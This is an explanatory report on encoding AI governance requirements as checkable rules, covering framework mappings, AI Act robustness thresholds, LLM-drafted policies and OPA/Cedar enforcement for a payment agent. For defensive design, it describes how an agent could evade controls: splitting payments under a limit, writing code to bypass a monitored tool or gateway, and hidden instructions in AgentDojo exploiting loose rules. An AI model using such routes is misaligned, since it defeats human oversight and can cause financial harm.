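### When a mapping hides a difference

Firms that answer to several frameworks want to collect evidence once and use it for all of them. Mappings are meant to allow this by listing which controls in one framework correspond to those in another. Bregkou reports how each of the 247 controls in the AI Controls Matrix compares with five other frameworks. A full gap means the other framework has nothing that matches the control.

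| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap | Rated alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4, a German catalogue for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 | Highest |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 | High |
| AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 | High |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 | Moderate |
| NIST AI RMF and its generative AI supplement | 18 | 119 | 110 | Lower |

The AI Act fully covers 50 of the Alliance's controls, about 20 per cent. This figure does not measure how much of the Act a firm has met once it has implemented the whole matrix. Measuring that would require starting from the Act's duties and looking for a control that satisfies each one.

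The ratings also involve judgement. AIUC-1 has a larger share of full gaps than the AI Act but a higher rating, which Bregkou defends by saying that AIUC-1 deliberately leaves 97 of its 104 gaps to other standards. Yet she describes the AI RMF's gaps as intentional too, and it gets the lowest rating. The high score for ISO/IEC 42001 also calls for some caution, because a broad duty to manage a risk can seem to cover any specific safeguard against it, even if an auditor would accept quite different evidence for the two.

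For example, MDS-08, the checksum control, could easily be mapped to Google's control on model and data integrity, since both guard against tampering. A dated record showing that this year's checksum matches last year's would satisfy most of MDS-08, but it would leave most of Google's control unproven, because that control also covers the data and code that went into the model. Conversely, a firm that signed its data, code and models could claim to meet Google's control without running the regular comparison that MDS-08 requires. Marking the two as equivalent would let a compliance tool copy a pass from either control to the other, even if the firm had not met the second one.

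Reusing a control mapping after a catalogue changes version can introduce errors. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* links NIST's AC-03, on access enforcement, to three controls in the matrix, including MDS-07. In version 1.1 of the matrix, MDS-07 is about hardening a model against adversarial attacks. An assessor would check AC-03 by seeing whether the system turns away an unauthorised user, but would need results from attacks on the model to check MDS-07. The Cloud Security Alliance may have renumbered its controls between versions, or the link may always have been loose. Either way, software that applied the old mapping to version 1.1 would file access logs as evidence of model hardening.

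A simple way to test a claim that two controls are equivalent is to check whether an assessor would accept a record that passes either one as evidence for the other. The 500-euro transfer without approval passes `pay-1` but fails Google's Agent User Control if that control is read literally.

### Security catalogues and model behaviour

Most of these catalogues grew out of information security, which traditionally protects systems against attackers. Many worries about AI concern a model that does the wrong thing without being attacked. People disagree about how far security controls can help with that.

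NIST argues that the security of an AI system is closely tied to the IT infrastructure it runs on, and that many organisations already know how to select and assess SP 800-53 controls. Another argument for using these controls is that a limit on what an agent can do works regardless of why the agent tries to do it. The payment rule blocks a 50,000-euro transfer without human approval whether the agent misread an invoice, fell for a fraudulent email or was pursuing some aim of its own. Some security controls also address behaviour directly. The January outline extends impact analysis to bias and drift, and MDS-10 in the AI Controls Matrix requires monitoring for sudden shifts in a model's predictions.

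One objection to NIST's overlay is that its method for choosing controls has no obvious way to include failures that involve no attacker. The method, described in the outline, starts from a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and looks for controls that counter them. NIST recognises this problem in its work on incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering one part of its guidance for cybersecurity incidents and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, since a technically secure system can still cause harm through bad decisions.

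The Cloud Security Alliance is trying to extend its matrix in this direction. Security MEA's *CSAI Foundation Advances Efforts to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* describes a planned Catastrophic Risk Annex covering loss of human oversight and uncontrolled system behaviour. When Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) reported on the annex in May, the available material contained no specific control text. The Alliance planned pilot assessments for the first half of 2027. Until it publishes the controls, it is unclear whether they will be closer to the checksum or to "Establish security boundaries for agents."

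Security catalogues seem well suited to harms that an agent can cause only through a controlled system, such as a payment system or a file store. They are weaker where each step is permitted but the steps together cause harm. Suppose the payment agent has to pay an approved supplier 30,000 euros and can't reach a manager. It could send three payments of 10,000 euros, and the rule would permit each one. A control on daily totals would catch this and would be easy for a program to check, but the firm would have to anticipate split payments before the agent tried them.

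## Turning a written requirement into an exact rule

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness, which is roughly the ability to keep working properly despite errors, unusual inputs or attacks. A program can't evaluate that requirement as written, so someone has to replace it with an exact condition, such as "the system resists at least 94 per cent of the attacks in this test suite". The program then checks that condition, whether or not it means the same thing as the original requirement.

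### Measure, threshold, inputs and exceptions

Suppose the firm's policy also says that the payment agent must be "appropriately robust against fraudulent invoices". To test this, a programmer first needs a measure. She could count the forged invoices that the agent tries to pay, or only those that lead to a payment. The payment rule blocks transfers to unapproved recipients, so the second count could be close to zero even if the agent tries to pay every forged invoice.

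*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of a misleading measure. A skin cancer app claims to detect melanoma with 99.8 per cent accuracy, but melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program answering "no melanoma" every time could score about as well. Plain accuracy also treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally serious, so a developer who uses it is making a medical judgement, perhaps without realising it.

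The programmer must choose the threshold separately. Resisting 94 per cent of forgeries might be acceptable for a firm that receives two a year but ruinous for one that receives two hundred. She also has to specify which forgeries to use, how many, and which version of the agent to test. Because a language model may treat the same invoice differently on two occasions, she must decide how often to repeat each test and whether one failure in ten counts. The rule also has to deal with exceptions. If a real supplier inflates a real invoice, it is unclear whether paying it is a robustness failure or an ordinary accounting mistake.

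An agent that refuses every invoice would resist all fraud, so the rule needs a second measure, such as the share of genuine invoices paid on time. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues treat how to balance several measures as a separate choice. Here, someone has to decide how many late payments to accept for each fraud prevented.

The payment rule already settles most of these decisions, but it doesn't specify how to round amounts. It takes `amount` in whole euros, so software has to round a transfer of 10,000.60 euros. The transfer needs human approval if the software rounds up to 10,001, but not if it rounds down to 10,000.

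European standards may not help providers much in setting numerical thresholds. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) describes the AI Act's definition of robustness and related provisions as insufficiently specified, and supports standards that take account of context. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect prEN 18229-2, a standard on accuracy and robustness now in preparation, to deal mainly with procedure, because standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of value and scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates across fields. Providers will probably have to choose their own thresholds and defend them.

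### Governance-as-Code

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose that providers declare these choices openly. Their framework turns the Act's technical requirements into 43 criteria that a program can mark as passed or failed. Nine cover robustness testing, eight cover the risk registry, seven each cover data lineage (where the data came from), human oversight and audit logging, and five cover output monitoring. The criteria run as Rego policies before release, at release and while the system is in use.

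Some lose little in translation. One compares a fingerprint of the documents that a chatbot searches with the fingerprint taken at the last assessment, and requires a new assessment if they differ. "Appropriate" robustness is harder, and for that the framework has a formula:

threshold = the larger of (floor) and (baseline − tolerated loss)

The baseline is the robustness the provider claimed in its technical documentation. The tolerated loss is how far the system may fall below that claim. The floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard.

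With an illustrative floor of 90 per cent, a claimed baseline of 97 per cent and a tolerated loss of 3 points, the threshold is 94 per cent. If the provider had claimed only 92 per cent, subtracting the tolerated loss would give 89, so the floor of 90 would apply. A system that resists 91 per cent of attacks would therefore fail under the first claim and pass under the second, so providers benefit from making modest claims. A provider that claimed 97 per cent could also lower the threshold to the floor by declaring a tolerated loss of 7 points. Much of the protection depends on the floor, which is the hardest of the three numbers to find for a system that produces free text.

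The criterion requires the measured result to be at least the threshold, and the threshold to be at least the floor. If software calculates the threshold with the formula, the second comparison can never fail, so it is useful only when someone enters the threshold by hand.

The paper's example shows how easily such a rule can go wrong. In a test with 200 attacks on a chatbot, 23 per cent extracted its hidden instructions and 8 per cent elicited prohibited advice. Paul and Nandy write that both figures "exceeded" the threshold, but they define the threshold as a minimum pass rate, so a system fails when its pass rate is below the threshold. The pass rates in this test were 77 and 92 per cent. Both would fail if the threshold were 94 per cent, but the second would pass if it were 90. Paul and Nandy do not publish the chatbot's baseline, tolerated loss or floor, so a reader cannot tell which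 case applies. If the comparison were reversed in code, it would release the systems it should hold back.

For bias, they use eight features of a chatbot's answers that a program can measure.

| Feature | What the program measures |
|---|---|
| Recommendation valence | How positive or negative the advice sounds |
| Risk framing | Words of caution compared with words of opportunity |
| Hedging | Rate of words such as "may" or "perhaps" |
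| Recommendation strength | Number of direct instructions |
| Register | Reading level, as a US school grade |
| Claim density | Assertions per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) |
| Qualification rate | Frequency of disclaimers and refusals |
| Numeric specificity | Explicit figures offered |

The test sends the same request many times, varying one detail about the user, such as age band, income bracket, region or gender. The system passes only if none of the eight features differs between groups by a statistically significant amount.

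In 500 queries to the advisory chatbot, the test found that three of the eight features depended on who the user seemed to be, most strongly risk framing and recommendation strength. It is unclear whether this is bias. A more cautious answer to a 70-year-old investing her pension may simply be good advice, and the criterion has no exception for it. A chatbot that recommended a worse product to one group in the same tone might also pass. A provider that runs fewer queries is more likely to pass, because a smaller sample is less likely to show a statistically significant difference. Paul and Nandy accept that their features will miss some biases.

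### The two case studies

Paul and Nandy tried the framework on two business systems and compared the results with those of a manual audit by lawyers and engineers. The first was the advisory chatbot, a high-risk system that answers 12,000 queries a day. The audit and the framework produced the same eight findings. For example, the operators had rebuilt the chatbot's document collection every week without reassessing it. Over three rebuilds, its rate of false or invented answers rose from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent on a fixed set of 500 questions. A third of the 42,000 question-and-answer pairs used to fine-tune the model had no recorded source.

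The second system writes marketing copy, and both methods produced the same four findings for it. Its safety filter blocked 99.2 per cent of overtly harmful outputs but let through 34 per cent of claims that were technically true but deceptive. A provider could therefore report excellent results by choosing the first measure.

The manual audit of the chatbot took 72 hours, while the audit using the framework took 18. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing failures the software flagged. The other four hours almost certainly don't include writing the 43 criteria and the suite of attacks, so the saving would be largest for a firm that repeats the audit often or uses criteria written by someone else.

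The match with the manual audit is encouraging but weak evidence that the criteria capture the law. It covers only two systems, and no independent team appears to have replicated the results. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that a "failure" means a gap relative to their own reading of the Act. If the auditors read the Act the same way, both methods would share any mistake in that reading. Their reading may be wrong for the marketing system, which they classify as limited-risk even though three of its four findings cite Articles 10, 11 and 15, which set duties for high-risk systems. A lawyer might count only the fourth finding, that AI-generated content lacks a machine-readable mark, as a violation.

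### A sample of 50

One of the eight findings about the chatbot concerned human oversight. Staff had checked 50 of the day's 12,000 answers, about 0.4 per cent. The framework calculates how many they should check to "detect a 5% quality deviation at 95% confidence", and it flagged 50 as far too few. Paul and Nandy do not report the required number, and the quoted phrase has at least two reasonable meanings.

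The requirement could mean that if 5 per cent of answers are faulty, staff should have at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing one or more faulty answers. The chance that *n* randomly chosen answers are all sound is 0.95 to the power *n*, which must be no more than 0.05. The smallest *n* that meets this condition is 59.

It could also mean that the staff should be able to estimate the fault rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. The usual formula, which assumes the least favourable fault rate of 50 per cent, gives a sample size of 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05², or about 385.

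| Meaning | Answers to check | What 50 answers achieve |
|---|---|---|
| See at least one fault if 5 per cent are faulty | 59 | A 92 per cent chance |
| Estimate the fault rate to within 5 points | 385 | An estimate to within about 14 points |

So the team was short by either nine answers or 335. "Far too few" fits the second meaning better, but a firm could adopt the first, check nine more answers a day and claim to meet the same written criterion.

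The number also depends on other choices. If the firm assumes a fault rate near 5 per cent instead of 50, the second formula gives 73, although its approximation is rough at such low rates. If reviewers miss half of the faults they read, the first calculation gives 119. The period matters too. Pooling a week of checks at 50 a day gives 350 answers, which is more than enough for the first meaning and slightly too few for the second, but a fault that appeared on Thursday might go unnoticed until the weekend.

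The volume of traffic hardly affects how many answers staff need to check. Correcting the 385 for a total of 12,000 answers lowers it only to 373, and a chatbot with a thousand times the traffic would still need about 385. The figure of 0.4 per cent therefore shows very little, although it sounds damning, and a rule that required staff to check a fixed percentage would be wrong for nearly every system.

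### Language models as translators

Working through a long policy clause by clause is slow, so several teams have used language models to draft the rules. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline called Policy-to-Tests (P2T). It splits a document into paragraphs and looks for sentences that seem to contain duties. A language model then fills in a form for each rule, recording who must comply, under what conditions, with what exceptions and on what evidence. Another model call looks for errors, and a further one repairs them. The pipeline then merges duplicates and marks the rules it classifies as testable.

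Datla and colleagues compared the pipeline's output for four documents with rules that people had extracted by hand. Human annotators identified the passages that contain a rule, and coverage in the table is the share of those passages from which the pipeline produced at least one rule. Field match, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the contents of the form agree with the human version.

| Document | Distinct rules | Marked testable | Coverage | Field match |
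|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33% | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| NIST AI RMF | 117 | 44% | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule (US health data) | 77 | 86% | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard | 140 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.30 |

The pipeline did worst on the AI Act, where it produced nothing for nearly half the relevant passages, and only a third of the rules it extracted seemed testable. Datla and colleagues claim that the rules closely match strong human baselines. The claim is fair for finding the right passages but hard to reconcile with the last column. In a separate comparison of models and settings, the best version reached a coverage of 0.94 but a field match of only 0.39.

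The human annotators didn't fully agree with each other either. Their agreement was 0.83 on whether a passage contained a rule but only 0.63 on whom the rule applied to, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of the low field match may therefore be due more to the documents than to the model.

Datla and colleagues also tested whether extracted rules change behaviour. They gave an assistant three rules from the HIPAA Privacy Rule and sent it 60 prompts, 40 of them disguised or built up from several parts. Violations fell from 34 to 5 per cent. A language model judged each answer against the extracted rule, so the result shows that the assistant followed the rules it was given. If the extraction had dropped a condition from the law, the judge would have had no basis for detecting the omission.

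The recurrent errors they list include dropped qualifiers, nested exceptions, duties that depend on another section, and the blurring of "may", "should" and "shall". The payment rule has the kind of structure that causes trouble. A model could, like a hasty reader, mistake human approval for a general override, and the resulting rule would still look complete and fit the form.

The pipeline costs about 20 dollars for all four documents. Datla and colleagues estimate that an experienced annotator needs five to eight minutes per rule, or four to seven hours for the AI Act articles alone. But because the field match is so low, someone still has to compare each rule with its source, which cancels much of the time saved.

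### Policies that lawyers can write

IBM's Granite.Trust tools give lawyers and engineers a shared format instead. In *Granite.Trust Policy Tools*, Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026) explain that each policy is a YAML file listing what a model's reply cannot contain and what it may contain. One example policy is for a tourism assistant in a country where adults may drink. If a minor asks about beer, the reply may give the legal drinking age but must not include information that "normalizes underage alcohol consumption". A second file, for a country where alcohol is prohibited, rules out any information about alcoholic drinks.

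The file is structured, but the constraints inside it are free text that a language model has to interpret. For example, a reply that mentions a neighbouring country's lower drinking age might normalise underage drinking or might just be accurate, and the format does not define "normalise". Free text may be reasonable for conversation, where an exact list of forbidden sentences would be useless, but a limit of 10,000 euros needs an exact rule.

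IBM tested the format with two small groups. Six people, including legal experts and AI scientists, reviewed 102 draft policies and reduced them to 80, mostly by merging duplicates. Three legal experts then wrote a new policy from scratch and copied the YAML into Word to edit it. Both groups largely ignored the fields that specify how the application should respond to a forbidden request. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest that developers can add these later, but a programmer might then make a policy decision alone, such as whether to refuse outright, hand the user to a person, or reply as normal and log the exchange for review.

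### Compiled rules and their departures from the text

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, give the language model less freedom. Their compiler turns a written policy into rules that allow or block an agent's actions, but the model can choose only from a fixed list of conditions. Ordinary software then checks whether each candidate rule could work at all. In an airline policy, 29 of 79 candidates (36.7 per cent) had structural defects, and in a retail policy 7 of 53 (13.2 per cent) did. For example, a retail clause told the agent to authenticate customers at the start of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every action until the customer had been authenticated, including the two lookups that perform authentication, which made authentication impossible.

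Software can detect such a deadlock without interpreting the policy, but it cannot detect a rule that runs without errors and misstates the policy. One telecoms clause required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent without the rule had completed its task. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

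A clause can also have two defensible meanings. The airline policy requires the customer to confirm changes before the agent makes them. An unrestricted agent broke the policy in 66.3 per cent of its changes if each change needs its own confirmation, and in 36.8 per cent if one "yes" covers a whole announced batch. The compiled rules reduced the rate to 2.6 per cent on either reading. Yu and colleagues also compared their hand-written checker with a language model acting as a judge. The two gave different verdicts on 77 of 159 actions, and 43 of those differences were about what the confirmation clause required.

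For the payment agent, the equivalent question is whether a manager who approves "this month's invoices from the printer" has approved one payment or six. The input `human_approval` can only be true or false, so someone has to decide which before the rule runs.

A follow-up study, *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026), used compiled rules to train agents as well as to block them. The tests came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. Yu lists three compiled rules that depart from their clauses. The rules for creating a calendar event and for deleting an email check only that the user asked for some change, by looking for any of twelve expressions such as "send", "pay" or "update". If a user writes "send Anna the minutes" and a hidden instruction tells the agent to delete an email, the word "send" satisfies the deletion rule. The third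 rule comes from a clause about the recipient of an email but checks the links in the message.

The same word list makes the rules too strict in other cases. One user asked the agent to "add an event", and the rule blocked the request because "add" is not among the twelve expressions. Yu sums up the general problem by calling such a check "exact with respect to its predicates, not to the author's intent".

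When the rules are also used to measure results, errors in the rules distort the measurements. Training reduced the share of runs with a violation from 37.2 to 10.3 per cent, but this count leaves out any malicious action that the faulty rules permit. The benchmark's own measure of successful attacks, which doesn't rely on the rules, fell from 12.4 to 0.5 per cent, which is better evidence that the training worked.

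Yu recommends replaying an agent's past runs through the rules before training and looking for legitimate requests that the rules refuse. This takes little effort and finds rules that are too strict. It would not reveal that the deletion rule is too lenient, because that requires a request that someone already knows the rule should refuse.

### Case-by-case judgement and declared thresholds

Some lawyers would object to turning such a requirement into an exact rule at all. EU product-safety law deliberately states the result a product must achieve and leaves the method open, partly so that the law does not go out of date. These lawyers would read "appropriate" as an instruction to consider the circumstances, including the system's purpose, the people it affects and the harm an error would do. A number chosen in advance cannot reflect circumstances nobody foresaw. People also tend to aim for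 whatever number they are given, as FedRAMP found when its providers treated a 30-day limit as a target.

Paul and Nandy reply that choosing a number is unavoidable. A provider has to decide whether to release its system, and that decision implies a threshold even if nobody writes it down. Once the provider declares the threshold and records where it came from, an assessor can argue that the floor is too low or the tolerated loss is arbitrary, which is much harder to do when the standard exists only in an auditor's head.

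The reply is convincing where someone can contest the number. Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems may assess their own compliance, so an outsider might first see the threshold when an authority investigates. Readers of *Governance-as-Code* cannot contest the chatbot's threshold either, because the paper does not give its value. Declaring a threshold also does less to expose a poor measure than to expose a poorly chosen number. An assessor can easily ask why the figure is 94 and not 96, but may not notice that the test counts completed payments and ignores attempted ones.

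The objection is strongest against treating a pass as proof of compliance, which Paul and Nandy don't do. They warn that a pass shows only that the encoded criteria were met and cannot replace legal judgement. The firm could apply the same caution to its invoice test. A result below 94 per cent would stop the release automatically, and a result above it would go to a person who knows what kinds of fraud the firm faces.

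## Policy engines and default deny

Even an exact rule can't stop a payment until software applies it to every request. The policy engine only returns a decision, so a second program, the enforcement point, has to carry it out. The enforcement point sits between the agent and the tool it calls, holds each request until the decision arrives, and then allows or blocks the request.

### From tool call to decision

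Suppose the payment agent wants to send a supplier 10,001 euros. It produces a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and supplies its arguments, in this case the recipient and the amount. The firm's payment gateway, which serves as the enforcement point, intercepts the call. It then looks up two facts that it shouldn't take from the agent: whether the finance department has approved the recipient, and whether a human approval is on record. Finally it sends this request to OPA:

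```json
{
  "input": {
    "amount": 10001,
    "recipient_approved": true,
    "human_approval": false
  }
}
```

OPA evaluates its rules and returns `{"result": false}`, and the gateway refuses the transfer. If the firm has turned on decision logging, OPA also records the decision under a unique identifier. The response can include the same identifier, according to *SuccessfulPolicyResponse*, a documentation page from Styra, the company that created OPA. The gateway can save it with each transfer so an investigator can later find the request behind a suspicious payment.

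Many agents have no such checkpoint. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies distribute "skills" for agents, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tool interfaces. A skill comes with written rules, for example that destructive actions need confirmation. The paper argues that nothing in today's deployments enforces these rules, and that the software trusts the agent to follow them. Sandboxes can confine an agent's files, credentials and network access, and research systems such as AgentSpec and Progent check individual tool calls, but neither approach covers rules that depend on what happened several steps earlier.

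### What default deny requires

Under default deny, a system refuses every request that no rule expressly permits. In Rego, one line makes refusal the default. That line cannot block a payment that never reaches the engine, or prevent a gateway from misinterpreting the engine's reply.

Every action therefore has to pass the enforcement point. This is hard to guarantee for an agent that can write and run code. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes its own function for sending emails and so bypasses the email tool its operators monitor. The payment agent could similarly bypass the gateway if it found the firm's banking password, so only the gateway should have that password. The gateway must also send the bank exactly the transfer that OPA evaluated, so that the agent cannot change the amount after the decision.

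Errors, timeouts and missing answers must also end in refusal. Open Policy Agent's *Integrating OPA* explains that when a decision is undefined, meaning that the rules produce no value, OPA still returns status code 200, the web's usual signal of success, but without a result. This reply is easy to misread, and the gateway also receives it after requesting a rule that doesn't exist, perhaps because a programmer misspelt its name.

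| What the gateway receives | Likely cause | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Status 200 and `{"result": true}` | A rule permits the transfer | Pay |
| Status 200 and `{"result": false}` | No rule permits the transfer | Refuse |
| Status 200 and `{}` | The decision is undefined | Refuse |
| Another status code | A configuration or runtime error | Refuse |
| No reply within two seconds | The engine or network is slow or down | Refuse |

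A gateway that blocks a transfer only when it receives `false` would pay in the last three cases. The programmer should instead make the gateway pay only when it receives `true`.

If every failure of the policy engine leads to refusal, an hour of downtime stops all payments for an hour. At worst, a firm would pay some invoices late. For an agent that orders medicines for a hospital, refusing an order could be more dangerous than allowing it unchecked, so the operators would need a person ready to take over.

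### The payment rule in Rego

Here is the payment rule as a list of what the agent may do:

```rego
package payments

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.recipient_approved == true
    input.amount <= 10000
}

allow if {
    input.recipient_approved == true
    input.human_approval == true
}
```

The word `input` refers to the request. A rule applies only if every line inside its braces holds, as if the lines were joined by AND. Rules that share a name are alternatives, so the two `allow` rules work as if joined by OR.

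If a request contains no amount, the Rego condition `input.amount <= 10000` is undefined rather than true or false, and the rule that contains it produces no value. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* notes that "not equal" comparisons behave the same way, so `input.amount != 5` is also undefined. The `default` line supplies `false` when every rule named `allow` is undefined. Styra's *Rego Keyword* recommends it so that a missing field leads to a refusal instead of an undefined answer.

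An expression with the keyword `not` holds when the condition it negates is false or undefined, so two expressions that look equivalent can behave differently. If `human_approval` is false, both `input.human_approval != true` and `not input.human_approval == true` hold. If the field is missing, only the second holds.

The same payment rule can also list what the agent may not do and permit everything else:

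```rego
package payments

default allow := false

allow if not deny

deny if input.recipient_approved != true

deny if {
    input.amount > 10000
    input.human_approval != true
}
```

Both policies contain the line `default allow := false`, and both give the right answer in all eight rows of the original decision table. A tester who tried only complete requests would find no difference between them. With incomplete requests they differ:

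| Request | Allow if | Allow unless denied |
|---|---|---|
| Approved recipient, no amount, no human approval | refuse | permit |
| Approved recipient, 50,000 euros, approval field missing | refuse | permit |
| 500 euros, recipient field missing, no human approval | refuse | permit |
| Empty request | refuse | permit |

In each case a missing field makes the relevant `deny` rule undefined, so `not deny` holds and `allow` becomes true. The default does not apply, because OPA uses it only when `allow` has no other value.

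A programmer could repair the "allow unless denied" policy by writing `not input.amount <= 10000` in place of `input.amount > 10000` and changing the other conditions similarly, but she would have to get every condition right. If someone forgets a rule in this policy, the agent can make a payment it shouldn't, and perhaps nobody notices, whereas a rule missing from the "allow if" policy stops the agent from making some legitimate payment, and a colleague complains.

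Even the "allow if" policy has a gap. If a request has an approved recipient and a human approval but no amount, the policy permits the transfer, because the rule for human approval doesn't check the amount. This matches the logical formula, in which human approval removes the limit, but a manager presumably approved a particular sum.

### Errors and lists

A failed call to one of Rego's built-in functions also produces an undefined value by default, and the evaluation carries on. In an example from Open Policy Agent, a rule should report any user whose location is invalid, and it uses the function `sprintf` to put the user's name in the message. If the name is missing, the call fails and the rule reports nothing, even though the name has no bearing on whether the location is valid. A gateway that permitted every request without such a report would let this user through.

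Programmers can turn on a strict mode that halts the evaluation with an error when a function call fails. A well-built gateway treats that error as a refusal. Strict mode doesn't help with a missing amount, because a missing field is not an error in Rego. It is also unavailable for policies compiled to WebAssembly.

Lists cause a different kind of mistake. Suppose the firm lets the agent pay several recipients in one batch, and a programmer writes:

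```rego
some r in input.recipients
r.approved == true
```

Rego treats the condition as met if at least one recipient satisfies it, so a batch with one approved supplier and nine unapproved recipients would pass. The programmer should have used `every`, which requires all recipients to satisfy the condition. However, `every` also holds for an empty list, so the gateway should reject a batch with no recipients.

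### When the amount is null

The request is in JSON, which has a value called null that usually means "no value here". A null amount is different from a missing amount, because the field exists. A null amount could easily occur, for example, when software that reads scanned invoices can't find the total.

Common sense suggests that null is not "at most 10,000". In Rego it very probably is. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Reference* lists comparison operators that accept values of any type, and *package ast*, the documentation for part of OPA's own code, describes the order in which its general comparison function ranks different types:

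null < true or false < numbers < text

Under this order, null is less than every number. The documentation doesn't specify that the `<=` operator uses this function, but Microsoft's *regorus 0.9.1*, a separate program for running Rego policies, explicitly applies the same order to `<=`. A firm can check its own version of OPA by evaluating `null <= 10000`.

If OPA does follow this order, both versions of the payment policy permit a null amount to an approved recipient without human approval. The payment software might then reject the transfer, treat null as zero, or look up the total in the supplier's records, which could be 80,000 euros. An amount of `true` or `false` would also pass. Text ranks above numbers, so the text "500" would fail the check, and the "allow if" policy would refuse a small payment whose amount arrived in quotation marks unless a human had approved it.

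The remedy is to check the amount before comparing it:

```rego
valid_amount if {
    is_number(input.amount)
    input.amount > 0
}
```

Adding the line `valid_amount` to both `allow` rules makes OPA refuse transfers whose amount is null, text, missing or negative, even when a human has approved them. The catalogue entry for `pay-1` doesn't mention any of these cases, so the programmer has to think of them.

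### Cedar

Amazon Web Services developed Cedar, an open-source policy language that builds default deny into the engine. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) sets out its main principles. Cedar refuses a request unless a `permit` policy applies to it, and any `forbid` policy that applies overrides every `permit`. The order of the policies does not affect the decision.

In Cedar, the payment rule could look like this:

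```cedar
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"Pay",
  resource
)
when {
  context.recipient_approved &&
  (context.amount <= 10000 || context.human_approval)
};
```

The symbols `&&` and `||` mean AND and OR, and `context` contains facts about the request. The policy has no default line that a programmer could forget to include.

Cutler and colleagues illustrate `forbid` with a to-do list application. One policy lets any user create a list, and another forbids interns from doing so. An intern's request to create a list matches both policies, and Cedar denies it. The finance department could likewise freeze payments to a supplier under investigation by adding one `forbid` policy. The payment rule would stay the same, and no later `permit` could accidentally lift the freeze.

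A Rego author has to design this behaviour. If one rule sets a decision to "permit" and another sets it to "refuse" for the same request, Open Policy Agent (OPA) returns an error. The author can instead chain rules with `else`, which makes OPA stop at the first match, so the order of the rules matters. OPA's documentation recommends using `else` sparingly.

Cedar is also stricter about missing values. A firm can write a schema that lists each field and its type, and a validator checks the policies against it before use. If the schema marks the amount as optional, the validator rejects a policy that reads it without first checking that it is there. The language defined in the paper has no null value, so the gateway must handle a null amount before it requests a decision. These protections depend on the firm writing the schema, running the validator and sending requests that match the schema.

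Cedar is less flexible than Rego, which can work through arbitrary lists and nested data, such as a deployment plan with hundreds of servers. Cedar has no general loops, which lets its developers guarantee that every evaluation finishes and prove other properties of its design with a model in the Lean proof assistant. An automatic solver can also compare two sets of Cedar policies and find a request on which they differ. For rules like the payment rule, which need only a few typed facts, Cedar's restrictions are a minor limitation and prevent most of the mistakes described above.

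Cedar was also much faster in tests that its developers published in 2024. The tests used three example applications and randomly generated inputs to compare Cedar with Rego and with OpenFGA, a language for permissions based on relationships such as "is an editor of this document". Cedar was 28.7 to 35.2 times as fast as OpenFGA and 42.8 to 80.8 times as fast as Rego. Most of the paper's authors worked at Amazon, and two of the three applications were OpenFGA's own examples. The Rego result may not apply to every program that runs Rego now, since Microsoft describes regorus as fast and lightweight. The difference is unlikely to matter much for a payment agent, because a language model often takes seconds to decide on its next step. Engine speed is more important for websites that check permissions thousands of times a second.

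### Splitting a payment

Each rule so far checks one request at a time, so neither the Rego nor the Cedar version would stop the agent from splitting a 30,000-euro payment into three. A limit on daily totals would, but only if the engine has access to the agent's earlier payments.

The simplest solution is for the gateway to keep a running total and include it in the request. If `paid_today` is the sum already paid to the same recipient that day, the condition for small payments becomes:

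```rego
input.paid_today + input.amount <= 10000
```

The first payment of 10,000 euros passes, because 0 + 10,000 is within the limit. The second would bring the total to 20,000, so it needs human approval. The addition also happens to handle null, because Rego can compare null with a number but can't add it to one. The calculation fails, the condition becomes undefined and the policy refuses the payment.

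If two requests arrive at the same moment, the gateway might send both with a running total of zero, and OPA would permit both. To prevent this, the gateway has to handle payments to the same recipient one at a time, or reserve the money before it requests a decision. The total must also include payments by the firm's other agents. An agent could still pay 10,000 euros a day for three days, so someone has to choose the period the total covers. A longer period catches more splitting, but it also sends more genuine invoices to a manager.

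The extra approvals may be less useful than they seem. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a large group of agents can produce more requests than people can properly review, and that a tired reviewer may approve requests without checking them. They also note that someone can lead an agent to the approval stage through a series of harmless-looking steps. A manager who sees only the final request would not know about those steps.

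### Policies on paths

Kaptein and colleagues generalise the problem of split payments. They define an agent's path as the sequence of steps it takes on a task, including calls to language models, tools and other agents. A policy is then a function that takes the agent's identity, its path so far, the action it proposes next and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. This probability would be 0 or 1 for the rule about split payments, but might be in between for a rule about leaking confidential data.

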